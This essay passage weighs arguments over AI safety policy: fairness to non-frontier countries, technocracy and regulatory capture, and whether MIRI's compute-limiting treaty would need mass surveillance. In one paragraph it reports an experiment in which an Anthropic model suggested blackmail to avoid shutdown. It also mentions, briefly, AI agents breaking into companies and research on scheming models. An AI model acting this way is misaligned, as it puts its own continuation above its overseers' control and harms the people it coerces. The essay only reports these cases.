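The campaigners' proposals would affect this route more than Anthropic's, because the campaigners' limits would also apply to new open-weight models. Amodei's proposals are aimed at China, but Aditya Sinha, an Indian policy professional, complains in The New Indian Express that for a country in third place "every instrument in the essay for slowing China also slows anyone else". He overstates the effect of the chip controls, since Nvidia could sell India the chips that it can't sell China. His complaint is fairer about distillation, because technical protections that stop a Chinese company from training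 on Claude's answers would also stop a start-up in Bangalore.

### What advocates can offer

Advocates reply that countries without frontier models have as much to lose from a catastrophe as anyone else, since human extinction would kill their people too. Smaller disasters can also cross borders. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, hit computers in about 150 countries, most of which had no part in making the tool.

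This is a good reason for India or Ghana to want limits on American and Chinese AI, but a much weaker reason to accept limits like the Diffusion Framework's, which left American companies free to carry on.

In practice, the campaigners' plans would bind the strongest countries first. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a cap like MIRI's would stop OpenAI and DeepSeek immediately but wouldn't affect most countries until chips became cheaper. MIRI would also deny chips to countries that refused to join an agreement led by Washington and Beijing, so a country that had no part in writing the terms might have little choice but to accept them. PauseAI's treaty would be open to every member of the United Nations, but being able to sign it wouldn't guarantee a country a say in the negotiations.

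Sharing the benefits of AI would make limits easier to accept, especially if the leading countries kept their existing models. Several proposals include some version of this, with very different conditions:

- Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies offers other countries a share of AI's benefits if they join the democratic side. India has avoided joining blocs since independence, so for India this could be an expensive condition.
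- The Diffusion Framework offered extra chips to companies that accepted American security rules and promised not to use the chips to violate human rights.
- The New Delhi summit produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes affordable access to basic AI resources. It doesn't ask countries to take sides, but it is voluntary, so nobody has to provide anything.

MIRI's and PauseAI's plans concentrate on caps, inspections and approvals, and mainly offer these countries protection from a disaster. The plans could add a duty to supply existing models cheaply to hospitals, schools and the people who defend public computer systems. A pause might make this easier to negotiate, since companies would give up less of an advantage by sharing models that nobody could use to build stronger ones.

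Countries familiar with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record would want such a duty to specify dates and amounts. The treaty commits five nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament but sets no deadline, and all five still have nuclear weapons.

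## Does AI safety policy hand power to a small group of experts and companies?

Critics inside the United States also complain that limits on AI favour whoever is already ahead, but they are talking about people and companies rather than countries. Critics on the left say that AI safety policy leads to technocracy, or rule by experts who are not answerable to voters. Free-market and open-source critics worry more about regulatory capture, in which the biggest AI companies would shape the rules to keep competitors out. The left mostly wants governments to regulate these companies harder, while the free-market critics want governments to leave developers alone.

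### Rule by experts

Cremer and Kemp, who both worked at university centres that study existential risk, made the charge of technocracy in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Following the political theorist Hélène Landemore, they define an "elite" as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. People who study existential risk fit this definition well. Most work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, billionaires pay for much of their research, and the field's best-known books rest on moral views that are rare even among philosophers.

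Cremer and Kemp point out that these scholars were seeking influence and getting it, including in a report by the UN Secretary-General. The scholars' unusual views would do little harm if they only discussed them with each other. Cremer and Kemp also worry about how governments act when frightened, as when the threat of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

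Most experts, including epidemiologists and bridge engineers, would fail Landemore's test. The more important issue is which questions experts get to settle. Researchers can estimate how likely a disaster is, but deciding which risks are worth taking involves everyone who might die, and Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies and surveys to help decide that. They also argue that diverse groups reach better answers than narrow ones, citing a theorem that the mathematician Abigail Thompson had attacked in 2014 as a misuse of mathematics. The case for giving people a say doesn't depend on that theorem.

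Cremer and Kemp also complained that the field was too reluctant to stop AI. *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, ranked AI as the greatest existential risk of the next century but recommended research on making it safe, not a delay or a moratorium. PauseAI and MIRI have since called for a halt, and the public seems to support the idea. In a survey cited in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), 59% of 2,407 Americans supported the 2023 open letters on AI risk, though an effective altruist group ran the survey. More democracy would probably mean stricter limits on AI, which weakens the technocracy charge as an argument against limits.

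### A close-knit field

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, who had earlier studied China's social credit system, and her colleagues examined how the AI safety community sustains itself. They analysed its web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes this work as an ethnography, a study of a community's habits and beliefs based on observation. Ahmed and her colleagues found that these activities reinforce each other. In their imagined example, a student reads *Superintelligence* in a campus club, joins the forums, takes a job at an AI company and then finds that the same community is shaping what journalists and politicians think about AI.

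This method works well for studying how a community recruits people and spreads ideas, but it can't measure the community's influence or show that its beliefs are wrong. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to examine AI ethics researchers in depth, so the study doesn't show that safety researchers are more insular than their critics. The editors of the journal issue in which the paper appeared told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that contributors reviewed each other's work. Researchers in small fields often have to do this.

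Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many safety researchers skip peer review, which takes months, and publish on LessWrong or on the AI Alignment Forum, which admits newcomers only if existing members trust them. It also reports that funders, researchers and company employees often live together or date each other. Even among the 2,182 peer-reviewed safety papers that Silva and Oduro collected, only 63 came out at the three AI ethics conferences, where researchers more often study the people AI affects.

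Researchers who agree with each other may not notice their mistakes. Transformer describes a paper that compares studies of scheming AI to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when scientists hoped that apes could use language and read too much into the animals' behaviour. That is a good reason for outsiders to check the field's findings. However, a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company demanded much less evidence for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Anyone who discounts the warnings because of groupthink should also discount the companies' promises.

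### Techno-bureaucracy

In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) is concerned with what happens to a political demand once officials call it "safety", more than with who the experts are. Brian Chen, the policy director at Data & Society, takes his main example from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War, the Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs and defined their "right to safety" as freedom from lawless violence. This made lawful violence by the police look acceptable. Reformers ended up improving police procedure while the prisons kept growing.

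Chen expects something similar with AI. A campaign against employers who use software to watch their workers all day could end with a rule requiring them to audit the software. The audit might find that the software works equally well on everyone, but the workers would still be under surveillance. He calls this a "techno-bureaucracy", and fears that it would legitimise the business it was supposed to control. De, Lima and Zou (2026) similarly argue in *What is Safety?* that AI companies' public statements about safety help make the companies look like legitimate authorities on it.

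This is a fair warning about weak rules, but it doesn't apply well to the campaigners, who want a ban on superintelligence rather than routine audits. Audits also don't always stop people from demanding more, since an audit that finds a serious problem can give campaigners the evidence they need for a ban.

### The free-market version

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued against licensing the developers of powerful models. He said nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model when building it, just as a computer maker can't guarantee what customers will do with a computer. In his view, a regulator that tried to guarantee safety would have to restrict access to the full model to governments and a few companies, while everyone else got a limited version or nothing. He thought this would create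 a dangerous imbalance of power if AI is as powerful as safety advocates believe. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and keep development open.

Howard uses the advocates' own premise against them by arguing that the more powerful AI becomes, the worse it is for a few people to control it. But more powerful AI also makes open release more dangerous. If a model could help a small group make a pandemic virus, publishing the model would give everyone that ability, and defenders can't distribute vaccines as fast as people can download files. Howard's approach works best for models whose worst uses people can survive and then punish.

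Marc Andreessen made the commercial version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the bans removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers, who he thinks usually win, are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source software.

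Andreessen invests in start-ups, so he too could profit from the policies he favors. The phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" is still useful because it separates motives from effects. People can support a regulation for completely sincere reasons even if it makes others rich.

A 2026 essay on dossier.today accepts that most "doomers" are sincere, but says they agree that the right people should be in charge and want to install a class of "permanent gatekeepers". It divides them into ideologues, who would prefer to halt AI but settle for a few approved developers, and companies such as Anthropic. It also compares AI safety to social media moderation teams, which began by removing misinformation and, it argues, became censors.

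The description fits supporters of the second strategy that Scott Alexander describes, who hope that safety-minded companies will be ahead when superintelligence arrives. It doesn't fit PauseAI or MIRI, which don't want Anthropic to build superintelligence either.

### How regulatory capture works

The standard account of how industries shape regulation comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain the regulation they live under, and that it mainly benefits them. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out new competitors and lets four companies charge 100 million customers an extra dollar a year. Each company gains $25 million a year, enough to pay for many lobbyists. Each customer loses only a dollar, so has little reason to fight the rule, and the start-ups it would prevent don't exist yet, so they can't object.

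If AI safety laws work like this, the biggest companies are likely to support them, and the laws are likely to burden small companies more than large ones. A fixed cost alone would create that unequal burden. If writing reports and hiring auditors costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 25% for a start-up that takes in $20 million. Over time, the regulator would probably also come to depend on the industry for information and staff, since few other people understand the technology.

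In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and using fear to get laws that would overload smaller start-ups with paperwork, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025). California had just passed SB 53, a law on AI safety reporting, and Anthropic was the only major AI company to have endorsed it.

### What the laws do

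SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also requires developers to report serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

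A start-up with $20 million in revenue therefore has to do almost none of the paperwork that Sacks described. If compliance did cost $5 million, the smallest company subject to the full requirements would pay 1% of its revenue. Amodei made this point in his reply to Sacks that October, adding that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

The lobbying doesn't fit the theory very well either. OpenAI, which was larger than Anthropic, lobbied against SB 53 and said it preferred uniform federal rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch, chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but before the law took effect the governor negotiated this down to $1 million, which is at most 0.2%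 of revenue for any company above the law's revenue threshold. Industry influence seems to have weakened the law, whereas a company trying to exclude competitors would want a law that was expensive to obey.

Anthropic could still benefit from a law that made its rivals do what it already did. Karpf suspects this, and says Amodei consistently asks for regulation that gives his company an advantage. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published safety frameworks before SB 53 passed, so the law can't have burdened them much more than it burdened Anthropic. Zeff also observes that a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy probably wouldn't antagonize the federal government.

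The theory fits proposals that go beyond reporting better. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that the government should create an agency to license the most capable models. A licence is a legal barrier to entry, the tool that Stigler thought industries wanted most. The same month, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, called this "openly regulatory interference", as *Measuring the Machine* reports. Amodei's proposal to let the government block unsafe models would have some of the same effect as a licence, especially if approval were slow or expensive.

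Pacing is the proposal most likely to benefit the companies, because they would agree among themselves how fast to go. Agreements between competitors to limit output usually raise antitrust problems, because they let the competitors charge customers more. AI companies might also be able to cut their large spending on training while still selling their existing models. Altman and Musk both welcomed the essay, although Altman's company had lobbied against SB 53. The summer's incidents may have frightened them, but Stigler would also expect this reaction from companies that get to write the rules themselves.

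Even the halt that campaigners want would have this problem, since it would protect the owners of the best existing models from new competitors. The owners clearly don't want that protection, because their investors are funding much better models. But a government that imposed a halt would also have to stop the owners from overcharging, perhaps by making them license their models to other companies.

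### Who would check the companies?

As a first step, Amodei proposes that each frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises and would report incidents. He compares them to the government supervisors who work inside banks, and gives METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, as an example of such an evaluator.

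Karpf replies that the law requires banks to accept supervisors, who can punish a bank that ignores them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earned a fifth of that would share an office with Anthropic employees doing similar work, and would eventually apply to join them. Evaluators who hope for a job at Anthropic may not want to embarrass it. Karpf compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

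METR is a good example because its staff are probably as independent as anyone available. Transformer reports that its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies, and that it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations close to effective altruism. METR began as a project of Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

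None of this shows that METR has ever softened a finding, but the public would have trouble telling if it did. The theory of capture fits AI safety best on this point, and it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

Requiring companies to accept evaluators would help, because a company couldn't throw them out for writing an unfavorable report, but it wouldn't be enough. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed inside Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded her colleagues discussing how to handle Goldman. The recordings, released in 2014, showed supervisors who were very reluctant to confront the company, even though they had the legal authority to do so. Evaluators of AI companies would need public funding, decent salaries and a waiting period before they could work for a company they had inspected. They should also be able to publish their findings without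 the company's permission.

Karpf also mentions former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan's suggestion that the agency could use its existing powers much more aggressively. This approach would avoid creating a new regulator for the industry to capture, but it mostly punishes companies after they have harmed someone.

### The money on both sides

Critics often say that safety advocates have bought their influence, and the advocates have certainly had a lot of money to spend. Cremer and Kemp added up Open Philanthropy's grants in December 2021 from its own database, and *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) reports some of Open Philanthropy's later policy spending. The table compares these sums with the industry's political spending.

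| Who paid | What for | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Grants on risks from AI | $196 million | Total up to December 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy | AI governance work at the think tank RAND | $10.5 million | 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | Small AI policy organisations | About $15 million | 2024 |
| Coefficient Giving | All AI safety work | More than $1 billion | Planned for 2026 |
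| Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others | Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to strict AI rules | More than $100 million | From August 2025 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards | $20 million | February 2026 |

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta has also backed political committees and that Sacks has launched his own. The philanthropists have spent more in total, but mostly on research. The industry committees can spend their money on defeating candidates, which gives the industry the advantage in elections. Both sums are tiny compared with private investment in American AI companies.

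Policy fellowships deserve more suspicion than research grants because they place donor-funded staff in the offices that write laws. Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist groups spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, but gave no source. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, give an example. In 2022, an Open Philanthropy programme placed a fellow, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They call this direct influence. But Heinrich had already co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which is a simpler explanation for his leading role.

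Ahmed raises similar concerns about the press. She said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that philanthropists pay for fellows in major newsrooms, and that roughly a fifth of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. The publication Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, still published a long article about the field's insularity, so its funding doesn't determine everything it publishes.

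Disclosure would be an easy partial remedy. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Readers can judge a study more easily when they know who paid for it, and this applies equally to studies funded by AI companies.

Money hasn't always given the safety movement control. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder. Helen Toner, who had worked for Karnofsky, later took over the seat. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors fired Altman, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff and investors. Landau-Taylor has stronger evidence that the movement's money and ideas helped start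 the companies that now dominate AI. Helping to found them worked against the goal of stopping a few companies from building dangerous AI.

### Does talk of doom distract from present harms?

Critics on the left also say that AI companies benefit from warnings about extinction, which draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) finds it suspicious that chief executives called for a slowdown just as Americans were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms.

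In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) describe alarm about AI as a "moral panic", the sociological term for public alarm that far exceeds the harm behind it. The press and politicians usually direct such alarm at an unpopular group, such as rebellious teenagers. Luccioni and LaCroix think the panic about AI is unusual because the people who make the product are promoting it. A company that says its software could destroy civilisation is also telling investors that the software is extremely powerful. If people blame "AI" for damage, they may also forget to blame the managers who decided to use it.

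Companies do sometimes use warnings about AI's dangers as advertising. But Luccioni and LaCroix treat the danger as largely fictional, which is harder to accept after OpenAI's agents broke into real companies. Their account also leaves out the many advocates who have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he began his public warnings, and PauseAI would end the business that the warnings supposedly promote.

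Public attention is also less limited than critics who make the distraction argument assume. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more than catastrophe did. Reading a headline in a survey is different from years of news coverage, but the coverage seems to have had a similar effect. Opposition to the harms that Lennard cares about grew during the same years as talk of extinction. Luccioni and LaCroix report that New York State, San Francisco and Thailand have all paused the construction of data centres, and protests have spread from India to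 France.

Legislators and donors face tighter limits. A senator's staff can work on only a few bills at a time, and a dollar spent on alignment research can't also pay for an investigation into a biased hiring program. Loi and colleagues, who work at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, cite $336 million in Open Philanthropy grants for safety research focused on alignment. The donors might otherwise have spent this money on more malaria nets rather than given it to AlgorithmWatch.

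Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer about a more plausible harm. Hickok thinks the money on both sides has polarised AI policy, so that politicians now support or oppose "AI safety" as a package and civil rights get too little attention. If that is right, advocates could help by supporting some laws on present harms for their own sake. California passed laws of both kinds in 2025, regulating companion chatbots and frontier models.

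### Campaigning in public

For about a decade, the movement's donors concentrated on persuading elite institutions, which is a large part of why the charge of technocracy is credible. Since 2025, many advocates have been trying to persuade the wider public. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for social media creators, one of whom had previously made videos about romance novels. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had attracted about 8,000 views since the start of 2025, but one video that it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million.

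Paying popular creators is advertising, and it can make the message cruder. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, released one about an experiment in which an Anthropic model suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped, so he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper, and it got 10 million views. But a movement that needs ordinary people's support has to convince them, and they can refuse. Hank Green, a science presenter whose channel ControlAI sponsored, still leans towards thinking it is "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone.

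The public may also change the movement's priorities. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk below job losses and damage to human relationships, so advocates who want a mass movement will probably have to care about jobs too.

Many AI safety advocates are also willing to fight the companies. Encode, a non-profit that supported SB 53, backed Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's restructuring. Zeff reports that OpenAI sent subpoenas to Encode and six other non-profits that had criticized it, demanding their communications about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Several non-profit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously, for fear of retaliation. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great. This conflict is evidence against the claim that these groups secretly work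 for the AI industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now campaigns for AI safety, worries that many of his allies are "too cozy" with the companies, but his complaint is that they ask for too little regulation.

### Who decides if there are no rules

Advocates' best reply is that a few companies already control frontier AI. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took hundreds of millions of dollars and more than 100,000 specialised chips. Safety laws did not create that barrier. Voters also had no say in which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic chose them.

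Howard would answer that open-weight models prevent this kind of control. They help, but someone has to pay to train a model before its weights can be published, and that is usually a large company that can stop publishing at any time. Leaving developers alone therefore preserves some competition but gives ordinary people little control over what the companies build.

The power companies already hold doesn't justify every rule that advocates propose, however. A reporting law like SB 53 takes a little power from the companies and gives the public some information. A licensing requirement takes more power from companies but may hand it to those that get licences, and a treaty backed by inspections gives governments a good deal of power. Advocates of the stronger measures need to explain who could overrule the licensing agency and how a company or a citizen could appeal.

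In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a way to rely less on such gatekeepers. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They argue that people and organisations adapt slowly, and that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on this than on AI's capabilities. They want to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

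Resilience means, for example, that hospitals can keep working through a cyberattack and that water companies fix their software before anyone breaks in. Thousands of organisations can do this work without first agreeing on how dangerous the next model will be, and most of it would be worth doing even if the doomsday warnings are wrong. It would probably do little against a superintelligence trying to get around every defence, so people who expect one soon will still want limits on AI development. AI companies would also still need rules, because a water company may need one of the strongest models to find its security flaws before an attacker does, and at present the model's owner decides whether it gets access.

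## Could advanced AI be restricted without authoritarian enforcement?

Governments could enforce a limit on AI today mainly by watching a few companies with enormous data centres. But some critics think a ban meant to last for decades would end in global surveillance, even if all its supporters cared about civil liberties. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more people each year could build whatever the ban forbids, and enforcers would have to watch all of them.

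### From a few data centres to everyone

Nick Bostrom gave the general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

In Bostrom's main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that in advance. If bombs were easy to make and only one person in a million wanted to blow up a city, about 8,000 people would have both the desire and the means to do it.

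The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop people before they act, no authority can make states cooperate, and some people want to do harm. Bostrom considers several ways out, including limits on dangerous technologies and much more effective policing. His extreme case is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. He doesn't recommend building it, and warns that it could make tyranny worse. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

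Bostrom's argument is also a problem for people who want to leave AI unrestricted. If anyone could eventually design a pandemic virus on a home computer, governments would want to monitor home computers even if they had never restricted AI.

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, applied similar reasoning to AI in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He warned that campaigners for a short pause might get an indefinite one, because temporary bans on technologies sometimes become permanent. He argued that sustaining an indefinite pause would require something like a world government that could hold back better chips and algorithms everywhere. He thought such a pause would probably do more harm than good, partly because it would delay new medicines and economic growth.

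In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to non-proliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI. They point out that knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread, that criminals can ignore licences, and that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Governments would therefore need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the limits. A single leak of a model's weights can also defeat non-proliferation, and a society that relied on it might not have prepared any other defence. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to escape human control in the way advocates fear, and they argue that drastic measures designed for a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

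MIRI's researchers want a halt but accept much of this reasoning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. Their draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips unmonitored. That limit would have to fall at the same rate to keep the same control over what people could build. The table shows the result, counting a good gaming card as a sixth of an H100.

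| Years of progress at the recent pace | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s | Who might own that much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 (about $500,000 in 2025) | Companies, universities and very few individuals |
| 1 | 5.3 | Small companies |
| 2 | 1.8 | Rich hobbyists |
| 3 | 0.6 | Someone with three or four gaming cards |
| 4 | 0.2 | Someone with one gaming card |

After four years, a system built to inspect half-million-dollar clusters would have to inspect computers in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it would be wrong to try.

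However, the table assumes that training methods would keep improving at their recent pace during a ban. Researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, which the ban would stop, and companies would have less reason to pay for research. If progress slowed to a tenth of its recent pace, the same decline would take 40 years instead of four. A ban that limited only computing power could therefore lead to mass surveillance fairly soon, but also holding back research might delay that for decades.

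### MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty would first limit training by the total number of calculations used. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10^22 calculations. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and anything larger would be illegal. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 calculations and about two years to reach 10^24, so a small cluster that escaped monitoring would be of little use for cheating, at least at first.

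Next, governments would have to find the chips. Within 120 days, each country would put every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Companies could keep their data centres, but somebody with 20 chips in an office might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

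Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. This gap in detection is serious because a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the upper limit in about 12 days. New chips would be easier to track. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, so inspectors could follow each new AI chip from the factory.

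Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, which would let people use an existing model but make it very hard to train a new one. If inspectors couldn't tell what a facility was doing, it would have to switch its chips off.

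A developer training a model between the two limits would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only approved methods. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree in writing before training started. Renting enough H100s to reach the lower limit costs roughly $6,000 to $8,000, at $2 to $3 an hour per chip. A university in Brazil could therefore need approval from both countries for a project of about that cost. The treaty allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but either government could veto them.

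The treaty would give two governments an extraordinary amount of power, and one of them is already authoritarian. But it wouldn't require either of them to watch the general public. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities without reading ordinary people's messages, and American inspectors work permanently inside nuclear power plants. Such inspections are compatible with a free society when they cover a small number of places known to be dangerous.

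### Limits on research

The treaty's research rules are harder to reconcile with a free society. They would restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training it across scattered computers, and on faster AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue.

Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Governments would track them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The group is tiny compared with everyone who owns a computer, but governments would be policing what its members think about and tell each other. Training methods are also harder to trace than chips, which have serial numbers, because a better method might fit in a few lines of code.

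The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside the government. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the courts never settled whether the law was constitutional. The case suggests that a democracy can restrict dangerous research without becoming a dictatorship, but also that such restrictions don't always keep information secret.

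The limits on research are the most illiberal part of the treaty, but without them the outcome calculated for gaming cards would follow. If a supporter promises a lasting ban without these limits, the ban probably wouldn't work.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a somewhat different system, in which AI hardware would automatically report to an international agency how much computing it had done, and the agency could lower the legal limit as algorithms improved. This might require fewer inspectors, but Scher and colleagues think that current hardware would be too easy to tamper with and that secure versions might take two to five years to develop. Lowering the limit also wouldn't solve the problem of gaming cards unless the reporting system eventually covered them too.

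Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that tracks researchers and concentrates chips, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence and managed to control it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would have unrivalled power. That seems right if superintelligence is close. Narayanan and Kapoor think it isn't, so in their view the treaty would concentrate power to prevent a threat that isn't real. Much of the disagreement about authoritarianism therefore comes from disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

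### Countries that refuse

A country that stayed out of the treaty would first lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If it tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members could use diplomacy and sanctions, and then other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Scher and colleagues note that putting chips in a few known places would also make them easier for members to disable.

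Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, was much blunter in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a March 2023 article in Time. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for armies. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to prevent such training.

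Critics accused Yudkowsky of threatening other countries with war, and some claimed he wanted to start a nuclear one. He replied on Twitter and in a note he added to the article on LessWrong that he hadn't called for nuclear first strikes or for violence by individuals. He meant an international agreement that states would enforce openly, so that any government could predict the use of force and avoid it, as people can avoid prison by obeying the law. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, keeps conventional strikes as a last resort if diplomacy fails.

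Yudkowsky did not propose nuclear strikes, but the accusation about war is basically fair. His proposal covers countries that never signed the agreement, and bombing them would be an act of war even after a clear warning. He can reply that destroying a machine that is about to kill everyone is self-defence, which would be a good reply if the attackers knew what the machine would do. But they would be relying on intelligence about a building full of chips, and intelligence can be wrong, as it was when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that didn't exist.

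Governments have already enforced limits on nuclear technology by bombing nuclear sites. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The 1981 attack destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then began a larger and more secret nuclear programme. A country that lost a data centre to bombing might build smaller ones underground.

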